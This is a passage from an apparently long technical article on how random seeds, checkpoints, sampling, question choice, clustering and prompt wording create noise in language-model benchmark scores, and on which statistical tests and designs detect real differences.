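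Now suppose that 10% of runs on both sides collapse, each scoring 20 normal SDs lower, and that the variant changes nothing. There is a 59% chance that none of the baseline's five runs collapses. Its SD is then small, and a single collapse in the variant triggers the means version. The false alarm rate rises from 3.4% to about 25%, and nearly all the false alarms make the variant look worse. In the other 41% of cases, a baseline collapse makes the threshold so wide that even a large real improvement fails to exceed it.

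Welch's test gives few false alarms under these conditions, about 2%, because one collapse raises the gap and its SE by the same amount. But collapses reduce its chance of detecting a 2 SD improvement in the successful runs from 77% to 27%, roughly the chance that no run collapses on either side and the test then detects the improvement. Reporting the collapse rate separately from the average of the successful runs is more informative, but five runs are too few to estimate that rate well, as the recipes that Choi and colleagues trained 59 times showed.

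Rare successes can also lead AdaStop to declare a difference that doesn't exist. Mathieu and colleagues simulated a program that scored far higher in 10% of its runs and slightly lower in the rest, so that its true mean equaled the other program's. AdaStop declared a difference up to 20% of the time. When the scores were evenly divided between two peaks, its highest error rate was 9.5%.

### Which distribution real runs follow

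All of these error rates depend on the distribution assumed in the simulation. Five runs are too few to show what distribution real results follow, so a researcher cannot use them to pick the best test. Large collections of repeated runs are the only direct evidence, and they are rare. The distribution of the 42 runs that Colas and colleagues split at random appeared to have two peaks, but those runs all came from one program learning to control one simulated robot.

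Knopov and Shvai checked their formula for equivalence tests against two larger collections of trained models. One has up to a thousand small image classifiers that differ only in their seed, and the other has 25 copies of the language model BERT, each pretrained from scratch with its own seed. With five or more runs per method, the predicted chance of showing equivalence was within 5 percentage points of the real one, even though the real scores were not exactly normal. This is encouraging for t-tests on these kinds of models. However, a failure that occurs once in 50 runs will often not appear among 25 copies of one model, and those copies can't be used to estimate how often a much larger model fails.

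## How much scores move when training is repeated

In August 2026 two researchers at a Greek AI company published *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, a study of how to make language models reason in Greek. They fine-tuned several open models, training them further on their own data. They scored many versions of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 Greek questions in math, commonsense and logic. The original model scored 77.2, and no new version beat it. For several weeks they blamed their training data and built five more datasets. Then they trained one configuration three times, changing only the random seed, and it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4.

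The SD of those scores is 4.4 points and their range is 7.7, larger than any effect the researchers had measured from changing the data or recipe. The seed determined the order of the training data and the starting values of the small set of extra weights adjusted in fine-tuning. The questions stayed the same and the model always output its most likely next word, so the whole spread is training noise. The result overturned five conclusions the researchers had already written down.

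Most of the drop came from logic, where the three runs scored 56.2, 35.6 and 54.0. Since the overall score averages three subjects, logic accounts for almost 7 of the 7.5 points between the low run and the first. The low run also failed to give its answer in the requested form on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two. Other measurements hardly changed. All three models reasoned in Greek, and their typical reasoning was 132, 148 and 152 words long.

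### How many seeds a comparison needs

The researchers used a standard formula to work out how many seeds they would have needed. If each side has n training runs with an SD of σ, the SE of the difference between the two means is σ√(2/n). A 5% test requires an observed gap of 1.96 SE. For a 90% chance of seeing such a gap, the true difference Δ has to be a further 1.28 SE larger, or 3.24 SE in total. Solving Δ = 3.24 × σ√(2/n) for n gives

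n = 2 × (3.24 × σ / Δ)²

With σ = 4.4, detecting an effect of 6.3 points takes 11 seeds per side (n = 10.2, rounded up), and detecting one of 3.2 points takes 40, because halving the effect quadruples the number of runs needed. The researchers did not have the resources for either design.

The formula treats the standard deviation σ as known, but three runs give a very imprecise estimate of it. The researchers report a 95% interval for σ of 2.3 to 27.7 points. Detecting a 6.3-point difference would take 3 seeds per side at the lower end of that interval and about 400 at the upper end. They also measured σ on only one model family, and say that applying it to the others is an assumption.

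The three scores look more like two good runs and one bad one than like ordinary scatter. The researchers say that roughly one run in three lands about 8 points low, but one bad run out of three is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1% to 91%. If the rate is a third, five baseline runs have a 13% chance of including no bad run. The two-SD threshold would then be tiny, since the two good runs in this study have an SD of 0.14 points.

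One accuracy effect did survive, a 6.9-point change in score from adding a second training phase. The estimate rests on 15 separately trained models, and a permutation test gave a p-value of 0.0008. The change is only 1.6 times the SD of a single run. The standard-error version of the rule would accept it, but the means version would reject it however many models the researchers trained, because its threshold stays at 8.8 points.

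### Comparing a method with itself

In *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions About Machine Learning Approaches* (2018), Reimers and Gurevych compared identical programs that label words in text, such as the names of people and places. The copies differed only in the random choices made during training, so any finding that one method was better was a false positive. On a standard name-finding dataset, a test at the 5% level produced such false positives in up to 26% of comparisons.

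The test checked whether the gap between two particular trained models would persist on other test sentences. Often it would, because one model had come out of training better than the other. But that gap doesn't show which method will produce the better model next time. A larger test set makes people more likely to draw that mistaken conclusion, since it exposes smaller differences between the two models.

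*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier et al., 2021) found that the sampling of the data, the initial weights and the choice of training settings all affected results markedly. Ideally, each repetition would redo everything, including the search for good settings, but that takes far too much computing. A design that leaves out the repeated search used 51 times less computing, and it comes closer to the ideal when the researcher varies as many of the remaining sources of variation as possible at once. By this reasoning, a study that changes the initial weights but keeps the data order fixed, as the Three-Phase Transformer paper did, will tend to understate its noise.

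### Scattered errors and failed runs

How much a model's score varies between repeated fine-tuning runs can differ greatly from task to task. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an older language model, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks from GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language-understanding tests. The standard deviation of the scores ranged from 0.07 points on QQP, where the model judges whether two questions mean the same thing, to 18.22 points on the SuperGLUE version of RTE, where it judges whether one sentence follows from another. They call these figures variances, but their formula takes a square root, so the figures are standard deviations.

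Zhou and colleagues also measured how often two runs gave the same answer to the same test question, averaged over all ten pairs of seeds. This makes it possible to separate chance differences on individual questions from real differences in quality between runs. Suppose two equally good runs disagree on a share d of N two-choice questions. On each of those questions one run is right and the other wrong, and each is equally likely to be right. The difference between their accuracies then has an SD of √(d/N), and each run's accuracy has an SD of √(d/(2N)). The table compares this prediction with the observed spread, using the standard size of each test set.

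| Task | Test questions | Two runs agree on | SD if all runs are equally good | Observed SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP (same question?) | 40,430 | 96.0% | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| QNLI (does the sentence answer the question?) | 5,463 | 96.8% | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 3,270 | 94.8% | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| WiC (same sense of a word?) | 638 | 79.1% | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| COPA (likelier cause or effect) | 100 | 67.6% | 4.0 | 12.8 |
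| RTE (does one sentence follow?) | 277 | 71.8% | 2.3 | 18.2 |
| MultiRC (is the answer correct?) | 4,848 | 76.2% | 0.5 | 12.2 |

On the three steady tasks, the prediction is almost exactly right. The five models were equally good and differed only in which borderline questions they got wrong. This noise shrinks as the test set grows. On COPA, which has 100 questions, the scores of five equally good models would have an SD of 4 points, so the version of the rule that compares means could not confirm a gain smaller than about 8 points.

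The observed spread is 8 times the prediction on RTE and 25 times on MultiRC, so some runs must have produced worse models. Five scores with a mean of 69.6 and an SD of 18.2 must include at least one of 60.5 or lower, on a task where guessing earns about 50. More test questions would not help here. Training set size doesn't explain much either. Zhou and colleagues found a correlation of only −0.25 between it and the spread, and MultiRC was unstable despite a fairly large training set. They also checked the popular belief that 42 is a lucky seed and found that no seed did consistently better than the others.

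### Training near a tipping point

The widest spread comes from an experiment with deliberately bad data. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 to label Yelp reviews as positive or negative, and in one condition flipped 40% of the 10,000 training labels.

| Seed | Accuracy, correct labels | Accuracy, 40% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
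| 1 | 94.5% | 95.7% |
| 22 | 94.5% | 83.5% |
| 7 | 94.0% | 27.2% |

The SD is 0.3 points with correct labels and 36.5 points with 40% of the labels flipped. The researchers attribute the larger SD to training close to a critical threshold. At 50% flipped, the labels would carry no information. At 40%, the model can still learn the correct pattern, but whether it does can depend on the initial weights and the order of the data.

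Nearly every method of comparison works poorly on scores like these. With the three runs on correct labels as the baseline, the band is 93.8% to 94.9%. Under the single-run version, a researcher who used seed 1 would conclude that flipping 40% of the labels improves the model. Welch's test on all six runs gives a p-value of 0.35, so it does not detect any harm from the flipped labels. When a change moves training towards a tipping point, the SD of the baseline does not predict the SD of the variant.

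Most of the study's other results come from single runs, and some look odd. On a question-answering task, Llama-2 scored 85.7 with correct training answers, 52.2 when 30% of the answers were wrong and 73.9 when 40% were. The extra wrong answers are unlikely to have helped, and an unlucky run at 30% is a simpler explanation.

Something similar may explain the weak logic score in the Greek study. Each logic question has three possible answers: true, false or unknown. In one configuration, changing the seed cut the share of true statements the model recognized as true from 84.7% to 17.3%, while its results on the other two classes stayed the same. The researchers conclude that the model had settled on a different default answer and had not lost any ability to reason. A score that depends on which of two defaults a model adopts will jump between two values, and its SD mostly reflects how many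 runs produced each value.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers and training rewards the good ones. Random differences early in training change which answers the model produces, and so what it learns from next. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a book about experiments on one or a few graphics processors, puts the SD between runs at about 5 points. With the formula above and 80% power, which replaces 1.28 with 0.84, detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 seeds per side, a gain of 3 points takes 44 and a gain of 2 points takes 99. Many published gains are about 2 points and are based on one to three seeds.

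The number of seeds needed grows with the square of the SD, so reducing the noise can take less compute than adding runs. Verma found that models stored with 4 bits per number instead of 16 had an SD about a third as large, which cut the number of seeds needed for one claim from 56 to about 7.

The saving depends on how well the researcher has measured the two SDs. If two setups are equally noisy and each has five runs, one sample SD will be at least three times the other about 6% of the time. With three runs each, that happens 20% of the time. The compressed models also have to be a fair stand-in for the full ones. Verma had claimed from a single seed that the 4-bit models were as good as the 16-bit ones, but retracted the claim because it did not hold up against the required number of seeds. An improvement found with the compressed models may therefore need checking on the full ones.

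Verma does accept one seed for some measurements, such as those of EAGLE-3, a method that speeds up text generation by drafting several words ahead and keeping those the main model agrees with. The number of words kept varied little from prompt to prompt (an SD of 0.082) and changed by only 1.6 percentage points across sampling settings, so Verma put an error of about 2 points on the single result. One seed is enough here because each prompt gives a new measurement of a finished system. When researchers measure a gain in accuracy from training, every test question goes to the same trained model, so chance variation in that training run can affect all the answers. Verma rules out single-seed claims about such gains.

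### Checkpoints as a cheap substitute

Nobody trains a very large model ten times to measure its noise. But training produces a series of checkpoints, or saved copies of the model, and their scores also go up and down. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, tested whether that movement could stand in for the variation between runs. Their group at the Allen Institute for AI trained 20 language models with a billion parameters each, ten that differed only in their initial weights and ten that differed only in the order of the data. They then evaluated 3,200 checkpoints and compared several measures:

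- Seed noise is the SD across models with different initial weights. Each model's score is its average over the last few checkpoints, which smooths out short-term movement.
- Data-order noise is the same calculation for the models that saw the data in different orders.
- Checkpoint-to-checkpoint noise is the SD of the last few checkpoints of a single run.

Scores can move considerably within a single run. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, scores from the last 30 checkpoints of one model spanned 1.7 points. This checkpoint noise also predicted the other two kinds of noise well, accounting for 82% of the variation in seed noise and 86% of the variation in data-order noise. Because it also requires no extra training, the group uses it as its standard measure.

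A strong correlation between seed noise and checkpoint noise shows that they tend to rise together, but they can still differ in size. If seed noise were always three times as large as checkpoint noise, the correlation would be perfect and a threshold of two checkpoint SDs would still be far too low. The group's definition of seed noise also excludes movement between checkpoints, but both kinds of noise affect a comparison of two final checkpoints. If the two were equal and independent, the true SD of a final score would be 1.41 times the checkpoint SD. A team could train a small model several times, measure the ratio and apply it to larger models, though the ratio might change with size.

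Heineman and colleagues calculate that nine checkpoints are enough for the sample SD to be within one true SD of the true value 95% of the time. This is a weak requirement, because it only rules out estimates more than twice the true SD, and two checkpoints already meet it. With nine independent checkpoints, the 95% confidence interval for the true SD is 0.68 to 1.92 times the estimate. Neighboring checkpoints are also not fully independent, because each one continues training from the last.

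Verma's book argues, by contrast, that variation between checkpoints cannot support any claim about how many seeds a study needs. The two views come from different kinds of training. Heineman and colleagues studied pretraining, where a model learns from scratch on a large body of text, and found no failed runs. In fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the most damaging noise comes from whole runs that go wrong. The last checkpoints of such a run may have similar scores that are all 8 points too low.

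Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, tested whether a short warm-up on artificial sequences, such as nested brackets, helps a model learn from ordinary text afterwards. They trained almost every configuration once. They compared the warmed-up model with the baseline at six checkpoints in the second half of training, and called a gain stable if its mean across the six exceeded its SD. For a model with 3 billion parameters, the gain averaged over ten benchmarks was 1.9 points with an SD of 0.5.

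The six differences all come from the same two training runs, so a lucky seed for the warmed-up model would raise all of them together. This rule can therefore test whether a gain lasts through a training run, but not whether it would recur with another seed. If the differences were independent, the rule would be a reasonable test, since a mean equal to one SD is 2.45 SE, which chance alone would exceed about 6% of the time.

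The design of Yamaguchi and colleagues' study provides better evidence. They tried the warm-up with four mixtures of training text at three model sizes, and 9 of the 12 combinations gained at least 0.6 points. They also trained control models that spent the warm-up on ordinary text. On average, these controls differed from the baseline by −0.2, +0.4 and +0.2 points at the three sizes, which gives a rough idea of how much scores move when little has changed. The gains from the bracket warm-up were 0.8, 1.4 and 1.3 points. Repeating an experiment under different conditions partly substitutes for repeating it with different seeds, because chance affects each combination separately.

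Averaging over ten benchmarks also made the results steadier. In a longer training run, the warm-up raised that average by 0.7 to 1.6 points at all five checkpoints compared. On a single grammar test, the differences at the same checkpoints were +3.0, +3.1, −2.2, −0.7 and −15.5. Someone who looked only at the last of these results would have concluded that the warm-up had badly damaged the model's grammar.

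### Choosing a steadier score

The way a benchmark is scored can matter as much as the number of runs. Heineman and colleagues calculated a signal-to-noise ratio for 30 benchmarks, using 25 models that differed in their training text. They divided the gap between the best and worst model by the checkpoint noise, after scaling both by the average score. The ratio was 11.8 on HellaSwag, a commonsense test, but 1.2 on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The best and worst of 25 equally good models would differ by about 3.9 standard deviations through luck alone, so accuracy on GSM8K could not show which text made the better model, at least for models this small.

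Heineman and colleagues then replaced accuracy with bits per byte, calculated on the text of the correct answer. A model that cannot yet solve a problem can still come closer to predicting the solution, so this score changes smoothly, whereas accuracy jumps between right and wrong. The ratio rose from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP, a set of programming problems. The change also made small experiments better predictors of larger ones. On GSM8K, models of 150 million parameters ranked pairs of training texts in the same order as models of a billion parameters 46% of the time with accuracy, no better than guessing, and 77% of the time with bits per byte.

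Each comparison used the same measure for the small and large models, so the 77% does not show that the winner in bits per byte would also solve more math problems. Averaging the last few checkpoints helps less, but it doesn't require a different measure. Across all 30 tasks combined, it raised the agreement between small and large models from 68.9% to 71.3%.

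## How much scores move when only the evaluation is repeated

Scoring one fixed model five times takes far less compute than training five models, but the scores can still vary a lot. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), an audit of tests in which AI agents use external tools, reports 23 runs of one unchanged setup on the 95 tasks of the LiveMCPBench benchmark. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. Part of the variation came from the grading, because in every run a language model writes new criteria for each task and then judges the agent's work against them.

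With that SD, the means version of the rule accepts a change only if the average score moves by more than 10.8 points. Because all 23 runs used the same 95 tasks, this threshold reflects how much the score would move if the agent attempted those tasks again, but does not account for how the agent would do on 95 other tasks of the same kind.

### Sampling noise and question noise

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two kinds of variation with a standard result, the law of total variance. Suppose a model answers question i correctly with probability pᵢ. If both the question and the answer are drawn at random, the variance of a single mark (1 for right, 0 for wrong) is

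total variance = variance of pᵢ across questions + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The first term is the question variance and the second is the sampling variance. Dividing the total by the number of questions and taking the square root gives the full SE of a score from one run.

Two hypothetical models both average 50% on 100 true-or-false questions. The total variance is 0.25 per question for each, so the full SE is 5 points. The first model always gets the same 50 questions right, so the SD over five runs is zero. The second guesses every answer, so its scores have an SD of 5 points. Under the two-SD rule, any change in the first model's score would pass. Wang gives the example of another model that always answers 52 of the same 100 questions correctly. It would score higher in every repeat, but a different set of 100 questions could easily reverse the order.

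Repeating the evaluation on the same questions doesn't measure question noise, because the choice of questions affects every run equally. If the 100 questions happen to suit the model, all five scores are too high by the same amount, and subtracting the mean to calculate the SD removes that shared error.

Most models fall between these extremes. In one example, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, spreads the probabilities of success evenly from 0 to 1. Wang found that real models' probabilities cluster near 0 and 1, and fitted a curve under which question noise and sampling noise contribute equally. Three studies measured how much each source contributes. Sälevä and colleagues sampled five answers per question from four models on a multilingual reading test. Zhou (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models on 99 programming problems, five times with each of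 two prompts. Nguyen (2026), in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, ran a small coding agent eight times on each of 128 software repair tasks.

| Source | SD over repeated runs, as a share of the full SE |
|---|---|
| Miller's example | 82% |
| Wang's fitted curve | 71% |
| Sälevä and colleagues, four models | 61% to 78% |
| Nguyen, one coding agent | 58% |
| Zhou, 16 models | 22% to 64%, median 50% |

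These shares follow from the variances in each paper. For Sälevä and colleagues, the full SE is the SD they obtained by redrawing the questions with one answer each. They also add the variation between seeds, but doing so counts sampling noise twice, as redrawing the answers did in Indeed's simulation. For the median model in Zhou's data, two SDs from repeated runs equal only about one full SE.

LiveMCPBench doesn't fit this pattern. If its tasks succeeded or failed independently, the full SE at a 69.4% average would be 4.7 points, and the true SD over repeats could not exceed that. The observed SD of 5.4 points could be due to chance, since there were only 23 runs, or tasks in the same run may tend to succeed or fail together.

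Some researchers set the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, to zero so that repeated runs agree, but Miller advises against this. If a model's chances of answering each question correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 1, then at temperature zero it would always get the questions above 0.5 right and the rest wrong. This removes the sampling variance but triples the question variance from 1/12 to 1/4, leaving the total unchanged. Wang found the same trade-off on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, where sampling noise dominated at temperature 0.8 and question noise at 0.2, with about the same total. The lower setting would have made the five scores look steadier without making the comparison any more reliable.

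### What this does to the false alarm rate

A comparison depends on the noise in the difference between two systems' scores, which can be much smaller than the noise in either score. Questions that are hard for the baseline are usually hard for the variant too, so much of the noise from the choice of questions cancels. How much cancels depends on how similar the systems are.

Wang measured this on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, using about 1,000 answers per question from each model. The question SE of the gap between two models was typically less than half its sampling SE, and about a sixth of it for two versions of a coding model trained from the same starting point.

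The table shows how these ratios affect the rule. It assumes that two systems are each evaluated five times on the same questions and would be equally good over all questions of that kind. A false alarm means the rule declares one of them better.

| Question SE of the gap, relative to the sampling SE for one run per side | Means version | Standard-error version |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 3.4% | 8.1% |
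| One sixth | 4.1% | 9.8% |
| One half | 10% | 22% |
| Equal | 27% | 44% |

The rule works well for small changes to one model but poorly for comparisons between dissimilar models. More runs do not help the standard-error version, because they lower its threshold without reducing the question noise. With a ratio of one half and 50 runs per side, its false alarm rate rises to about 59%.

A researcher who cares only about the questions in the test can ignore this. Wang gives the examples of a driving theory exam with a published list of questions and famous open problems in mathematics. But most benchmarks are meant to measure a more general ability.

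### Pairing by question

Miller treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a large, unseen pool. To compare two models, the researcher averages each model's scores on each question and takes the difference between the two averages. The SE of the gap between the models' overall scores is the SD of these differences divided by the square root of the number of questions. It includes noise from both the sampling of questions and the variation in each model's answers.

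Comparing the models question by question also removes most of the small-sample problem. Five runs on 200 questions give 200 differences instead of five scores, so the SD is well estimated and Student's multiplier is close to 1.96. The method needs results for individual questions, which many papers don't publish. The 1,000 answers shouldn't be treated as independent data points, because the five answers to each question share its difficulty.

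Wang illustrates the gain with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for models that solve about half of them.

| Analysis | SE of the gap | Smallest gap with p below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 6 points | 12 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over several answers | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per question | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over several answers | 1 to 2 points | 2 to 4 points |

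Pairing removes the shared question noise, and averaging removes the sampling noise. Either step alone leaves the other kind of noise in place.

In a second example, Wang used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, to compare two versions of a coding model as they trained from the same checkpoint. Version B scored higher throughout, but an unpaired analysis showed no meaningful difference. A paired analysis with one answer per task gave a z-score of 1.7, meaning the gap was 1.7 times its SE (p ≈ 0.09). Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised z to 3.5 (p ≈ 0.0005), close to the 3.6 expected from a question SE of one sixth.

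The higher z-score supports a claim about these two training runs on tasks like these. Each version was trained only once, so the analysis leaves out training noise.

Researchers who see only a published table can use Wang's rule of thumb. With one answer per question, the paired standard error of the gap between two models of similar accuracy p is roughly √(p(1 − p)/N), the same as the standard error of one model's score. For 500 tasks and 60% accuracy, that is 2.2 points, so a gap needs to be about 4.3 points. The rule fits most of the public results Wang checked, but it fails on multiple-choice tests when models score close to chance.

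Averaging can also make a trivial difference significant. In another of Wang's examples, one model has a 60% chance of answering each of 100 true-or-false questions correctly, and another has a 61% chance. With enough answers per question, the difference will be significant, but taking a majority vote among many answers would bring both models to 100%. The average can also favor the less useful model. If the user can try many times and has a reliable way to check answers, a model that solves every problem one time in ten is more useful than one that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, although their averages are 10% and 50%.

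### Are more repeats or more questions better?

Miller gives a formula for the smallest gap that a paired comparison will detect with 80% power. If each model answers every question K times,

smallest gap = 2.80 × √((question variance of the gap + the two sampling variances / K) / N)

Miller's example has 198 questions. Each model's probability of answering a question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the two models' probabilities have a correlation of 0.5. The paper gives 1/9 for the variance of the gap between these probabilities across questions, but its own formula gives 1/6 − 2 × 1/24 = 1/12. The results below use 1/12.

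| Design | Smallest detectable gap |
|---|---|
| 198 questions, 1 answer each | 12.9 points |
| 198 questions, 5 answers each | 7.7 points |
| 198 questions, 10 answers each | 6.8 points |
| 198 questions, unlimited answers | 5.7 points |
| 990 questions, 1 answer each | 5.7 points |

The second and last designs use the same number of answers. New questions reduce both kinds of noise, while repeats reduce only one, so a researcher with a large benchmark should run more of its questions before repeating any.

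Repeats make more sense when new questions are expensive to write and check. In Zhou's study, even unlimited repeats would narrow a single model's confidence interval by at most 23%, and by 14% for the median model. Wang's much larger gains come from comparing similar models in pairs, which removes most of the question noise before the repeats are averaged. Zhou's formula for the best number of repeats gives about six for the median model if a new verified problem costs as much as 100 runs of an existing one. Two or three runs are enough to estimate how much of the noise comes from the questions and how much from the runs.

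Zhou found that 12 of 15 neighboring pairs on the leaderboard could not be separated when the intervals allowed for question noise. Treating every repeated run as independent gave intervals about half as wide as they should be for new problems, but about twice as wide as needed for the fixed set of 99 problems.

### Questions that come in groups

The paired formula assumes questions are independent, but many benchmarks contain groups of related questions. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. A model that misreads a passage may get several of the questions about it wrong.

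Miller therefore recommends clustered standard errors. To compute one, the researcher subtracts the average score from each question's score, adds up the differences within each group, and squares each group's total. The SE is the square root of the sum of these squares, divided by the number of questions. If errors within a group are unrelated, the result is close to the ordinary SE. If the model always gets a group's questions all right or all wrong, each group counts as a single observation.

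For Anthropic's models, clustering raised the standard error on DROP from 0.44 to 1.34 points. It rose from 0.86 to 1.62 on MGSM, which has 250 math problems in ten languages, and hardly changed on RACE-H, a reading test with only three or four questions per passage.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, shows that the effect can be larger still, using math problems made from templates. Problems from the same template differ only in details such as names and numbers. Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems and measured how much one model's score varied between sets. The SD was 2.7 points with 100 templates and one problem from each, and 9.2 points with ten templates and ten problems from each. A standard 95% interval that treated the problems as independent was about equally wide in both cases, and with ten templates it contained the true score only 51% of the time.

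Repeated runs would not expose the problem, because they use the same templates. Clustering is also unreliable with few groups. Resampling whole templates raised coverage to only 85% with ten templates. On SWE-bench Verified, resampling whole code repositories gave 53% coverage when the 40 tasks came from two repositories, and 0% when they came from one.

Qiu corrects for similarity within groups by estimating it from earlier results on the same benchmark or from a separate pilot. If ρ is the correlation between problems from the same source and m is the number of problems per source, the interval must be √(1 + (m − 1)ρ) times as wide as the ordinary one. With ρ = 0.74 and ten problems per template, the factor is 2.8, and the wider intervals had roughly the right coverage. Tasks from the same SWE-bench repository are much less alike, with ρ of about 0.04, but 40 tasks from two repositories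 were still only as informative as about 26 chosen at random.

### One gain, two verdicts

These choices can change a verdict, as in Nguyen's test of a coding agent that runs on a small open model and fixes problems in public Python projects. Nguyen compared a modified agent with the baseline on 128 tasks from 19 repositories, running each agent four times per task. The baseline succeeded on 97 of 512 attempts and the modified agent on 118, a gain of 4.1 percentage points.

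The run-to-run SD of the gap was only 1.44 points, because most tasks had a predictable outcome. In eight attempts at each task, the baseline never solved 83 tasks and always solved ten, so the other 35 produced all the variation. The gain was therefore 2.9 times that SD.

Nguyen had chosen a stricter test in advance. Because tasks from one repository may succeed or fail together, the test randomly reverses the sign of whole repositories' contributions and checks how often chance produces an equally strong result. The gain needed a one-sided p-value of 0.025 or less to pass, but its p-value was 0.0405.

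| What could have turned out differently | Evidence | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| The agents' random choices on the same 128 tasks | gain of 2.9 SDs | about 0.002 |
| The tasks | 24 tasks improved, 11 got worse | 0.020 |
| The repositories | 9 repositories improved, 6 got worse | 0.0405 |

The middle row is a sign test on Nguyen's counts, which treats tasks as independent. The rows test different claims, and the evidence weakens as more is allowed to vary. The modified agent is very probably better on these 128 tasks, but it is less certain to be better on other projects, because three repositories with 27 of the tasks supplied most of the net gain.

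The gain in the first row is also less certain than it looks. In an earlier session on the same tasks, the unchanged baseline solved 103 attempts instead of 97. Measured against that session, the gain is 2.0 SDs, right at the rule's threshold. Nguyen had also chosen this agent because it led an earlier trial, and it was the third candidate tested. However, Nguyen estimated beforehand that a run of this size would detect a real gain of the required size only about half the time, so the failed test is weak evidence that the change doesn't help elsewhere.

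### Prompt wording

Five runs with the same prompt also don't measure the effect of wording. *ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on three benchmarks with many versions of each prompt. For multiple-choice tests, the versions had the same meaning but differed in the instructions, the order of the answers, the labels (such as letters or numerals) and the separators between answers.

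The models' score ranges often overlapped, so someone could choose a wording that put a preferred model ahead. The overlap on the third benchmark, SimpleQA, is harder to interpret because each version also used a different selection of questions, and the scores vary with both.

Lior and colleagues suggest running a cheap reference model on 100 versions of the prompt and finding the smallest number of versions whose average score usually falls within one percentage point of the average over all 100. They then test other models on that many versions. The number depended on both the model and the benchmark, but the number found with a small Llama model was a safe upper limit for a larger one, so the small model can be used for the first step.

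Whether differences caused by prompt wording count as noise depends on the claim. A company that will use one fixed prompt only needs results for that prompt. A paper that ranks models in general has picked one wording out of many, and its ranking may change with another. According to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), the usual confidence intervals at best reflect repeated sampling at identical settings, and leave out sensitivity to prompts, differences between questions, and the interaction between the two.

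### Small test sets and the normal curve

Miller's method relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which justifies using the normal curve to describe an average when there are many questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that many important benchmarks are too small for this. The AIME math contest, for example, has only 15 problems.

After a perfect score, the normal curve gives an interval of zero width, just as the bootstrap does. For a single model, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, an older formula designed for proportions, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely and then updates on the results. For 20 correct answers out of 20, both methods give a lower limit of about 84%.

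One study tested methods for computing confidence intervals on tens of thousands of simulated evaluations, each with 3 to 100 questions and a known true accuracy. With 100 questions, 95% intervals based on the normal curve contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and coverage was worse with fewer questions. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95%. When questions were clustered, Miller's clustered standard error was unreliable on small sets, and only a Bayesian model of the clusters had the right coverage. In paired comparisons, all the non-Bayesian methods performed poorly on small sets.

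Bowyer and colleagues accept that the normal curve works when its assumptions hold. They argue for avoiding it because nobody can say in advance how many questions are enough, and the alternatives are about as easy to use and no worse on large sets. In their simulations, the coverage of their Bayesian intervals was generally at least as good as the normal curve's, even when the models were much stronger or weaker than the intervals' starting assumption implied.

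Wang replies that with 100 questions the errors matter only for very small p-values. That seems right for the 5% decisions that most users of the two-SD rule make. With 92.5% coverage, 7.5% of intervals miss the true accuracy instead of 5%, a minor problem compared with the 49% that missed it when Qiu's problems came from ten templates. The objection of Bowyer and colleagues is much stronger on a test of 15 or 20 questions, or when a model scores close to 0% or 100%, and repeating the same questions five times does not address it.

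## What happened when such verdicts were tested again

Researchers can check a two-SD verdict by applying a proper test to the same scores or by collecting new runs to see whether the result replicates. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 allow such a check, and in some of them the published scores support a different verdict from the one reported.

### Thirty comparisons judged several ways

Jeon and colleagues applied both the rule and proper tests to one set of results. They studied six models of electrical brain recordings (EEG), five public and one of their own, on five benchmarks such as detecting Alzheimer's disease. These are not language models, but the statistics are the same. For each of the 30 model-benchmark pairs, they fine-tuned the pretrained model and a copy that started from random weights, using five seeds. They called the average gain from pretraining clear if it exceeded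 twice the SD of the five seed-by-seed gains, which is the paired version of the rule.

| Criterion | Gains | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Average above or below zero | 23 | 7 |
| Average beyond 2 SD | 5 | 1 |
| Paired 95% interval excludes zero | 7 | 2 |
| Significant after Benjamini-Hochberg correction | 4 | 1 |

The paper gives only the total of five for the last row. The split follows from its table of means and SDs.

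The rule was stricter than an uncorrected test at the 5% level. Jeon and colleagues use the population SD, which divides by 5 instead of 4, so the SE of each average gain is half their SD. Their threshold of 2 SD is thus 4 SE, and with 4 degrees of freedom, chance alone produces a difference that large in either direction 1.6% of the time. The 95% interval excludes zero when the average gain is above 2.78 SE, and three results fall between 2.78 and 4 SE.

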